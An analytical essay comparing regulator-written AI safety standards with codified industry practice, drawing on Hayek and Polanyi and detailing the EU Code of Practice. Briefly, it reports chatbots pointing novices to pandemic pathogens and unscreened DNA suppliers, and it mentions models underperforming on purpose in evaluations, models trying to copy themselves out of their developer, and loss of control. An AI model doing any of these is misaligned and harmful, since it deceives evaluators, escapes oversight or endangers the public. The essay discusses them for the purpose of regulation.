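# AI safety standards written by regulators and standards codified from industry practice: how they compare

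## What the two kinds of standard are

An AI safety standard is a text that sets out what a developer must do, or has promised to do, to keep its models from causing serious harm. Standards for the most capable models come about in two ways. In a regulator-written standard, a public authority or the experts it appoints draft the requirements. In codified practice, the drafters take the requirements from what developers already do or have promised to do. The first term describes who wrote the text and the second describes where its content came from, so one text can be both. For example, a legislature that copies an industry habit into a statute has both written a standard and codified a practice. Much of the law on advanced AI has come about in roughly this way.

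### Developers, harms and safety frameworks

The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early and influential definition of these models as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do, but they conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute.

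Lawmakers have since used the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in for capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, European and voluntary texts on this point and others. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the European AI Office can add smaller models by name. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations and also sets a revenue threshold for developers of $500 million a year.

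The harms at issue are severe. CSIS found that all the American bills cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI system itself. The current American texts set the threshold for catastrophe at around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. European drafters also included societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, and their list of serious incidents includes grave harm to a single person.

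A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Under the framework, the developer tests a model for a dangerous capability, compares the result with a capability threshold (a stated level of that capability), and adds safeguards if the model has reached the threshold.

Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a model that would let someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Before release, the developer gives novices a set of planning tasks, half of them with the model's help and half without, and has biologists judge the results. If the model helps little, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If it helps enough to cross the threshold, the developer must install filters that block such answers, limit access to vetted users, or hold the model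 back. Anthropic limited access in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model only a restricted release. CSIS notes the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk-management standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. The company frameworks were concrete about AI but weak on thresholds. They often gave no reason for where they set a threshold, and did not explain how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards require firms to justify their criteria, but they are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind.

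### How company practice came before law

Two sets of voluntary commitments turned separate company practices into common texts. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), bases them on the principles of safety, security and trust. Three of the commitments were to test security before release, share information about managing risks, and invest in cybersecurity (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The other five covered reporting of flaws by outsiders, marking of AI-made content, public reports on what models can do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on large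 social problems. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Some of the commitments involved third-party oversight, but the text did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account (Fortune, 2023).

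The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were closer to a safety framework in form. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to assess risks continuously, set thresholds for acceptable risk and be more open about both. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, but each company could decide how much mitigation was sufficient. AGORA's catalogue entry, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the text as three outcomes that companies are expected to realise. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations signed later, and CSIS puts the number of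 signatories at 20.

The binding rules that followed resembled what the companies had already agreed to. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step and argued that governments would have to go further. The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, set four broadly worded duties for the most capable models and left the detail to a Code of Practice that followed in 2025. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, and New York's governor signed a similar act that December. CSIS concludes that the heavier state bills failed and the modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, became law, but it does not see this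 as a simple handover from companies to legislators. President Biden's 2023 executive order supplied the computation threshold that most state bills use, and many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups gave advice in Brussels, Sacramento and elsewhere as these texts were drafted.

### Five questions that the debate runs together

People who argue over "self-regulation" and "government standards" are often arguing about different things. It helps to ask five questions of any standard, and to ask them separately:

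1. Who writes the text? It may be a legislature, experts whom a regulator appoints, a standards committee, a group of companies or one company.
2. Where does the content come from? The drafters may start from existing practice, from research, from rules in other industries or from their own view of the danger.
3. What form do the rules take? They can name a measure, name a result, or require the firm to have a plan.
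4. Does the standard bind? A developer may be free to ignore it, free to sign it, or subject to penalties for breaking it.
5. Who checks? The developer may check itself, or the job may fall to a regulator or to an independent verifier, meaning an outside organisation that tests or audits a developer against a standard.

The answer to one question settles very little about the others. CSIS reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the European code's working groups, insisted during the drafting that companies should not "grade their own homework". His complaint concerns only the fifth question. Outside testing would satisfy it and testing by developers alone would not, whether companies or officials wrote the standard.

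### Three ways to word a rule

The third question needs more explanation because the form of a rule determines what its author has to know. Theft of a model's weights is a useful example for comparing the forms. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

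A prescriptive rule states the measures a developer must take. For example, it might require the developer to keep model weights encrypted and to let nobody copy them without the approval of two employees. An inspector can check this quickly. But the rule is only as good as its author's knowledge of how thieves get in, and a developer that has found a better defence must still carry out the one in the rule.

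A performance-based rule specifies a result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require that a well-funded criminal group be unable to steal a model's weights. Someone then has to check whether the developer's defences work. Waiting for a real theft is a poor test because a theft may go unnoticed. The inspector would probably rely on hired attackers and on a judgement about how closely they resemble real ones.

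A management-based rule requires the firm to write, follow and document its own plan. For example, it might require each developer to assess who could steal its model weights, decide on protections, publish a summary and keep records. The regulator needs much less technical knowledge to draft this kind of rule, but a developer can comply in full by following a weak plan.

Frontier AI standards are mostly management-based, with some prescriptive parts. All nine texts that CSIS compared call for a framework, a risk assessment, mitigation and publication. All but one also call for some kind of security measures; the exception, which surprised CSIS, was Anthropic's proposed model law. Deadlines for reporting incidents are the clearest prescriptive element. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours where there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The European code sets graded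 deadlines, starting at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Where the main instruments stand

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. On the industry side, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body, that is, one set up by an industry to write and enforce rules for its members. It does not exist yet. Later that month, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed a fuller account from The Information, a technology news outlet, which relied on unnamed sources. According to that account, the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government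 oversight, and planned to model it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Where the content comes from | Form of the rules | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | Its own tests and judgement | Management-based, with thresholds the firm sets | Not on their own; SB 53 can make them binding | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
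| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the companies | Promises the companies would accept | General promises | No | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The British and South Korean governments and the companies | Company practice and negotiation | Management-based, with broad outcomes | No | No official checker |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Experts the Commission appointed | The AI Act's duties and company practice | Mostly management-based, with fixed deadlines | Signing is voluntary; the Act binds regardless | The European AI Office, plus outside evaluators with exceptions |
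| Harmonised standards | A European standards body | Consensus in committee | Varies | No, but following one brings a presumption of compliance | The authorities that enforce the law |
| SB 53, 2025 | California's legislature; each developer writes its own framework | Company frameworks | Management-based, with fixed deadlines | Yes | State authorities; outside audit is optional |
| Planned industry standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Earlier voluntary promises, among other things | Not settled | Enforcement powers not set out | Outside auditors it would accredit |

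Few of the seven standards in the table are purely of one kind. Company frameworks come closest to pure industry practice, but even they have acquired legal force in California. In a purely regulatory standard, officials would devise the content themselves, set it down as fixed measures, and enforce it with their own inspectors. None of the seven fits that description. SB 1047 came closer, with duties for developers, computing providers and auditors, but it never became law.

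Governments have helped shape the planned industry body, so it is not purely private. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that partly relays reporting by The Information, says the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The body would codify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which governments had helped to negotiate. Its organisers had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the federal centre that already tests some of them.

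The existing texts differ most on outside evaluation. SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, while a newer Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS. The European code also requires it, but exempts a developer whose model is similar to one already judged safe or who cannot find adequate experts.

Voluntary agreements have also begun to include outside checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in 2026 agreed that December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Under that arrangement, the developer picks the auditor. Six governments and ten AI companies back the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies accepted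 common technical standards and some independent testing. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and its reporter could not say how anyone would enforce the promises.

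## Who holds the knowledge that a safety standard needs

Defenders of codified practice rely largely on the argument that developers know far more than officials about dangerous models, so a standard based on what developers already do will be better informed than one that officials design. The idea is much older than AI, and its two main sources are a 1945 essay by an economist and a philosopher's work on skill.

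### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of the economy. He wrote that the facts about what people want and what resources exist are spread among many people, each of whom holds only a few pieces, often incomplete and contradictory. If one mind had all these facts, planning would be a matter of pure logic. Hayek asked how a society can use this dispersed knowledge when nobody has all of it.

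Hayek's answer depended on the kind of knowledge. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge available, though someone still has to choose the experts. But he thought his contemporaries overlooked knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A manager, for example, knows that a certain machine is standing idle, and a shipper makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a central office cannot get it from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that such decisions had to be left to the "man on the spot".

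The man on the spot, however, knows little beyond his own surroundings. Prices make up for this. In Hayek's example, a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal, and the price of tin rises. Its users economise, and some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek added in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), that competition also brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused.

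Hayek's 1945 essay comes closest to discussing codified practice near the end, where he wrote that people constantly follow rules and formulas they do not understand, and so benefit from knowledge they do not have themselves. People built these practices on habits and institutions that had "proved successful in their own sphere". An engineer who follows a laboratory's release checklist may be benefiting in the same way from the lessons of a mishap that happened before she was hired.

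Hayek wanted many firms to decide separately, so it would be a mistake to cite him in support of industry self-regulation. His target was the planning of a whole economy, though Makovi, in *The Freedom of the Prices*, argues that his idea of the rule of law has implications for modern command-and-control regulation, which is roughly what prescriptive rules are. Hayek called the delegation of planning to organised industries monopoly, and described it as a halfway house that few people like when they see it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he criticised it more harshly, arguing that it leaves the consumer at the mercy of firms acting together. The comparison is loose, because a common standard agreed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would not fix prices or output, but it would replace several separate judgements about safety with one.

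### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) is about knowledge that its owner cannot put into words, whereas Hayek's manager could tell somebody about the idle machine. A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may have the wrong idea of how he does it. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

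Polanyi distinguished two ways of being aware of something. A blind man with a stick relies on the jerks against his palm, but he attends to the obstacle at the far end. Polanyi called the man's awareness of the jerks subsidiary and his awareness of the obstacle focal. Nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, so a batsman who looks at his bat will miss the ball. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that it depends on details we use without attending to them. Polanyi summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell".

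Tacit knowledge can be partly recorded, and it can also pass between people who work together. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, though always incomplete, can identify some of the movements in a skill and may help in training. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he said that no one can fully write down the methods of scientific inquiry and that apprentices learn them from a master, as they would an art.

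Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities probably takes some skill that is hard to write down. To get the model's best performance, the evaluator may have to reword the instructions, supply better software tools, or notice that the model failed because the test was broken. An experienced evaluator may sense that a result is wrong before she can say why. The written protocol will give the number of attempts and the pass mark, but not her sense of when to distrust the score.

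### The argument for codified practice

Put together, the two ideas give an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the knowledge that a safety standard needs sits inside the laboratories.
2. Outsiders cannot acquire much of it cheaply.
3. The established practice of the laboratories embodies it.
4. A standard drawn from that practice therefore uses more of the knowledge than a standard that an official designs.

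*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, goes further. It argues that neither federal nor state regulators know enough to determine what AI should become, and that government therefore cannot regulate it effectively. But writing a safety standard requires knowing where a few severe dangers begin and which safeguards help, not what AI should become.

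The Foundation for American Innovation takes a milder view. It accepts that regulation can solve market failures. But it says that regulators cannot know for sure whether a rule will work, so they rely on rules of thumb and regulate too much in some places and too little in others. That seems right, but a company that writes its own standard cannot be sure what the standard will achieve either. The numbered argument avoids this difficulty because it requires only that developers know more of what matters than officials do, and that their practice reflects that knowledge.

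### Knowledge inside and outside the laboratories

Developers know a lot that nobody else does, and an official who writes a detailed rule without any of that knowledge is guessing. Developers know how they trained a model, what it could do before they added filters, and which attempts to get round the filters worked. They may also be using models internally that no outsider has seen.

But the danger of a capability also depends on what people can already do without it and what else stands in their way. A dispute over biological weapons is one example. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported an exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The researchers concluded that such models would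 make pandemic agents widely accessible.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argued that a regulator should ask how much a model adds to other sources, and whether it would be better to control the laboratories that can make pathogens, or the suppliers of the raw materials, than the model. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the Wikipedia comparison is no longer much of a guide to the danger. But someone drafting a standard would still have to ask biologists which laboratory steps beginners fail at, and ask DNA suppliers how they screen their customers. An AI company can hire a few such people, but it has no special access to the rest of the knowledge in their fields.

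The same goes for other outsiders. Intelligence officers may know which groups want a weapon and how far they have got. Government testers who examine models from several companies can compare them. The victim of a cyberattack knows what stopped working and how long the repairs took, while the developer may never learn that its model played a part.

Knowledge is also scattered among the developers, since each sees mainly its own failures. Polanyi illustrates the problem of scattered knowledge with a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team has to finish quickly. If the organiser divides the pieces and each helper works alone, few of the pieces in any one pile will fit together. The helpers work quickly only when they can see one another's progress and respond to it. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results, and Polanyi thought science would come to a standstill if they were isolated.

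AI developers publish some of their safety results and keep others private. The term "industry practice" is misleading if it suggests that developers share what they learn from the private results. A regulator, or an industry body whose members had to report to it, could learn things that no single developer knows if it saw every developer's records. Hayek's warning about statistics applies to either body. A monthly count of incidents would leave out most of what made them instructive, so the body would need the case reports.

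### What outsiders can learn

Polanyi's work supports the premise that outsiders cannot easily acquire laboratory knowledge. But turning a laboratory's habits into a standard means writing them down, which leaves out the tacit part. Defenders of codified practice tend to miss this problem. A small developer that adopts a larger rival's testing protocol is in much the same position as the medical student with the textbook.

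Tacit knowledge is a reason to leave certain judgements to experienced people, whoever writes the standard. For example, a regulator can leave room for judgement by requiring a plan or a result, while an industry committee can remove it by prescribing a fixed list of tests.

Regulators can also acquire some of the skill by hiring people from the laboratories, or by sending their own staff to work beside the developers' evaluators for a few months, which is close to the apprenticeship that Polanyi described. This is expensive, and a small agency may struggle to keep people whom the companies would like to hire back.

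An inspector does not need the whole skill, however. Polanyi observed that no scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can usually judge the fields next to their own. Because these areas of competence overlap, even fields as far apart as astronomy and medicine can share common standards. Similarly, a network security specialist who has never trained a model can tell whether a simulated company network looks real, and a statistician can tell whether ten attempts were enough.

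### Knowledge that a firm withholds

Much of the knowledge that officials lack is explicit. A developer could email them its test scores, a list of last month's successful attempts to get past its filters, and details of any attempted theft of its model weights. It may prefer not to, because rivals or a plaintiff's lawyer could use the information. Sometimes it has a good reason, such as when publication would reveal weaknesses to attackers.

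Dispersed knowledge and withheld knowledge call for different remedies. When the holder cannot readily convey what it knows, there is a case for letting the holder decide. When a firm could share its knowledge but chooses not to, deferring to it gives it a reason to keep quiet, since a regulator who knows less will leave it more freedom. The natural remedy is to require disclosure, in confidence to an official if publication would be dangerous. A rough way to distinguish the cases is to imagine asking the firm's head of safety a direct question under oath. If she could answer it, the firm is withholding the knowledge. If she could only demonstrate the answer by doing the work, the knowledge is tacit. If she does not know, the regulator may need to require a test that nobody has yet run.

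Hayek defended traders who, like some AI developers, kept their knowledge to themselves. A dealer who notices that copper is cheap in one town buys it there, and his purchase raises the price, so other buyers and sellers respond to what he knows even though he tells no one. When a developer discovers that its model will help with a serious attack and stays silent, no price changes, and neither rival developers nor possible victims take precautions.

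Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure duties work only if the agency has the expertise and staff to identify the relevant information and verify it. They also warn that some disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect. An agency that does not know what to ask for can receive thousands of pages and learn little from them.

Governments withhold knowledge as well. An intelligence service may know that a hostile group is trying to use a particular model but refuse to tell the developer for fear of exposing its source. Companies that draft a standard among themselves would have to set their thresholds without that information. A regulator might get it but then be unable to explain the threshold to the people who have to meet it.

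### Whether established practice is well tested

The premise that practice embodies the knowledge seems to me the weakest of the three.

The case for codifying industry practice would hold if something had weeded out the bad practices. In Hayek's account, competition does this, because a manager who uses a wasteful method loses money and his rivals notice. According to *The Road to Serfdom*, this depends on the owner of a property gaining from the useful services it renders and suffering for the damage it does to others. Where nobody can charge the owner for the damage, as with factory smoke or deforestation, Hayek accepted that some form of direct regulation had to replace prices.

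The catastrophes that AI safety standards address fit this exception well. They would fall mostly on outsiders, and they are rare enough that a bad practice can look successful for years. Suppose five developers follow a careless practice for three years, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per year. If the risks are independent, the chance that nothing happens in those 15 developer-years is 0.99 to the power of 15, or about 86 per cent. With a practice ten times safer, the chance is about 98.5 per cent. An observer who began by thinking the two practices equally likely should, after three years without a catastrophe, raise the probability of the safer one only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

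Developers get much better feedback on common failures that hurt them. If a filter blocks too many harmless requests, customers complain the same day. If users find an easy way round it, they soon share screenshots. Developers' habits in these areas probably reflect a lot of experience, and an official would be unwise to ignore them. Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence about rarer events if developers record them and share the records.

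Developers have some reason for care because, as a defender of codified practice can point out, a catastrophe would expose them to lawsuits, lost customers and a public backlash. But a court has to trace the harm to the model before it can hold anyone liable, and it cannot make up for mass deaths. Fear of a disaster that has not happened also gives a company little help in judging which of two precautions works better. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), a reappraisal of Hayek, raises a broader doubt about competition as a guide, pointing out that innovation has inherently unpredictable consequences, so its benefit to the common good is ambiguous. Proposals for competing private regulators are partly an attempt to make competition reward safety.

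Science, as Polanyi describes it, is a better model than the market because scientists can identify a bad method without waiting for a disaster. They judge whether their colleagues' published work is plausible, accurate and original. If AI developers published their test methods and outside specialists criticised them, industry practice could earn some authority before any catastrophe. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can suppress original work for a time, and a consensus among a handful of companies could have the same faults.

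### What officials can find out, and what they may misread

Regulators can run their own tests, hire specialists, order firms to hand over records, and ask for advice, as the European Commission did in the consultation behind its Code of Practice. With enough legal power and money, a regulator could see every developer's records as well as the evidence from outside the industry. The numbered argument leaves this out, because it compares codified practice with an official who knows only what he started with.

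A regulator might still misread the reports it receives. Guha and colleagues cite synthetic biology in 2010, when a research advance led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would build dangerous pathogens. A later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most people in the amateur movement were still learning the basics. Officials had plenty of reports about the new technique, but they also needed to know how hard it was to use.

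Gathering experts in one place does not guarantee good judgement either. Polanyi recounts that in 1945 a British funding body asked the Royal Society to list scientific subjects that universities were neglecting. The society's committees included some of the country's best scientists, but Polanyi, who sat on the chemistry committee, found its list vague and trivial. The man who had signed the request called the committees' reports "rather disappointing", and Polanyi never received the recommendation that most concerned his own post. Polanyi opposed the scheme from the start, and choosing research topics differs from limiting a known danger. Even so, industry committees that write by consensus risk producing similarly vague documents, as much as public ones do.

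Officials can also press for too little caution. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance*, a personal essay from March 2026, discusses the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its own restrictions and allow military use of its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The essay uses Hayek's argument to defend the company, arguing that its engineers knew better than officials did how the models fail. But it also argues that the power of private AI firms justifies public rules that apply to everyone.

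That division of labour has some basis in Hayek, who wanted the state to act through general rules. *The Road to Serfdom* describes rules that deal with typical situations and are useful even though the people who write them cannot foresee whom they will help. A law requiring every large developer to report serious incidents is closer to this idea than an order telling one company which filter to install.

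### A threshold for cyber capability

Suppose a drafter wants to set a capability threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a moderately skilled criminal group shut down a hospital's computer network when the group could not have done so before. To set this threshold, the drafter needs at least eight pieces of information, the last of which is a judgement about what is acceptable.

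| What the drafter needs to know | Who holds it | How codified practice would obtain it | How a regulator would obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the model gets in a simulated attack, with filters off and good tools | The developer; government testers, if they have access | Take over the developers' tests and results | Order the results, or test the model directly |
| Whether the simulation resembles a real hospital network | Hospital technicians; security testers | Hire them or ask their advice | Consult them, or send in an inspector |
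| What criminal groups can do without the model | Police, intelligence agencies, security firms | Buy security firms' reports; go without secret material unless an agency shares it | Get a briefing, some of it secret |
| How criminals are using models now | Each developer, for its own users | Pool records, if the developers agree | Require reports from every developer and compare them |
| How much harm an attack does and how long recovery takes | Past victims; insurers | Use public accounts and paid advice | Collect incident reports, by law if necessary |
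| How fast defenders can repair the flaws that a model finds | Software makers and hospitals | Learn from reporting flaws to them | Consult them and check repair records |
| How well filters and access limits hold | The developer; outside testers | Adopt the safeguards now in use | Order independent tests |
| How much added risk is acceptable | Nobody holds this as a fact | Developers decide | A legislature or regulator decides |

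Suppose the developer's model completes the simulated attack in three attempts out of ten. An official might find this reassuring, since the model usually fails. The developer's evaluator knows that an attacker can try again, and that if the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A hospital technician might point out that a failed attempt on a real network can set off an alarm, so the attacker may not get ten tries. Or she might notice that the simulated network has none of the old, unpatched machines her hospital still runs, in which case the score understates the danger.

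An intelligence analyst's knowledge could change the assessment again. If the groups she worries about can already carry out the attack with tools bought online, the model adds little for them, whatever its score. But if they have repeatedly failed at the step that the model performs well, three successes in ten may be far too many.

Developers would start out knowing more about their models' raw performance and the day-to-day behaviour of their filters. A regulator with legal powers could more easily compare developers, collect reports from victims and obtain secret intelligence. Each could fill some of the gaps in its knowledge by asking the other, though developers could refuse to answer unless a law required them to.

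More information would not settle the question in the last row of the table. Developers and officials might agree that a release would raise the yearly chance of a major hospital attack from 2 to 3 per cent and help thousands of defenders find flaws in their own systems, but still disagree about whether to allow it. The developer's greater knowledge of the model would give it no special authority to decide how much danger hospital patients should bear.

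## How the European Union's Code of Practice was written

The European Union had outside experts write the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice, which is its standard for the most advanced models. Developers, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts. The chapter is the most complete standard yet written under a regulator. It is a good test of how much knowledge a public process can gather from scattered sources, and of how much of a regulator's standard comes from industry.

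### The legal basis

Article 55 of the AI Act gives four duties to the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would; assess and reduce the systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread widely through the products that other firms build on those models.

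The AI Act does not specify which tests count, how strong security must be, or how much risk a developer may accept. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply these details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, to assess whether a code covers the Act's duties and to publish their findings. The Commission can also adopt a further legal act to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union.

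### Drafters, drafts and consultation

Thirteen independent experts wrote the full Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance within companies.

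The six vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of company frameworks with international standards described earlier, and Markus Anderljung, who led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The drafters therefore had some knowledge of company practice before any developer commented.

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024. The European Commission reported that the opening consultation drew almost 430 submissions and that nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting that September. The first draft followed on 14 November. According to the Commission, the experts based it on the consultation and a workshop for model developers.

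Developers had a separate channel from then on. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records 354 written submissions on the first draft and further developer workshops, with minutes provided to the other participants. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the others could answer polls during the working groups' online meetings, type questions into a form, fill in a questionnaire, or ask to speak. Organisers selected ten speakers in advance for each meeting, so most participants never had a chance to argue a point aloud with the drafters.

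The second draft, of 19 December 2024, reorganised the text into commitments and measures and added some preliminary performance indicators to show whether a developer was meeting a commitment. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March, the experts dropped the indicators, sharpened the reporting duties and set out 16 safety commitments. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission promised a final version in May, but critical comments led to a pause and a further round of consultation with developers. The Commission published the final text, with ten safety commitments, on 10 July 2025.

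The experts cut less than the fall from 16 commitments to ten suggests, because they moved several subjects into measures and appendices. In the third draft, outside assessment and whistleblower protection each had a separate commitment. Outside assessment is still compulsory in the final text, with exceptions. But whistleblower protection is weaker, because a promise not to retaliate is now only one example of what a "healthy risk culture" might include.

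### The ten commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text and a statement by the nine experts. Each commitment comes with measures that explain how to meet it.

Commitment 1 requires developers to write a safety framework, much like those that companies had already published. The developer must define and justify its risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and reassess it at least once a year.

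Under commitment 2, the developer identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, using a list that ranges from privacy to the concentration of power. For each risk, it must write scenarios of how the risk could lead to harm.

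Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The developer gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents or interviews with experts. It then tests the model, works out the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Evaluators must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

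The analysis continues after release, when the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer cannot sue them over their findings, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

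Under commitment 4, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must have at least one measurable tier that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get round its safeguards. If the risks are too high, it must reduce them before going ahead, which may mean holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model. But the developer itself chooses what level of risk is too high. In the hospital example above, a signatory, rather than an official, would set the level of cyber capability it considers unacceptable, and would have to state that level and justify it to the AI Office.

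Commitment 5 requires safeguards that hold up against determined users. Its examples include filters, training a model to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted customers access first.

Commitment 6 requires developers to protect model weights from theft. A developer must name the attackers it is defending against, including outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also defend against insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

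An appendix on security pairs each objective with a named measure. For example, the developer should encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security to prevent access to them. The developer may instead use another measure that meets the same objective. This softens the main weakness of prescriptive rules, since a developer with a better defence can keep it.

Commitment 7 requires a report on each model, normally by the day of release. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must also provide the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can see more than the score. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months.

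Commitment 8 is about responsibility within the company. A developer can meet it by giving oversight to a board committee and having an executive with no stake in research or products monitor the risks. Commitment 9 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Commitment 10 requires a developer to keep technical records for ten years and to publish summaries of its framework and model reports, but only as far as publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

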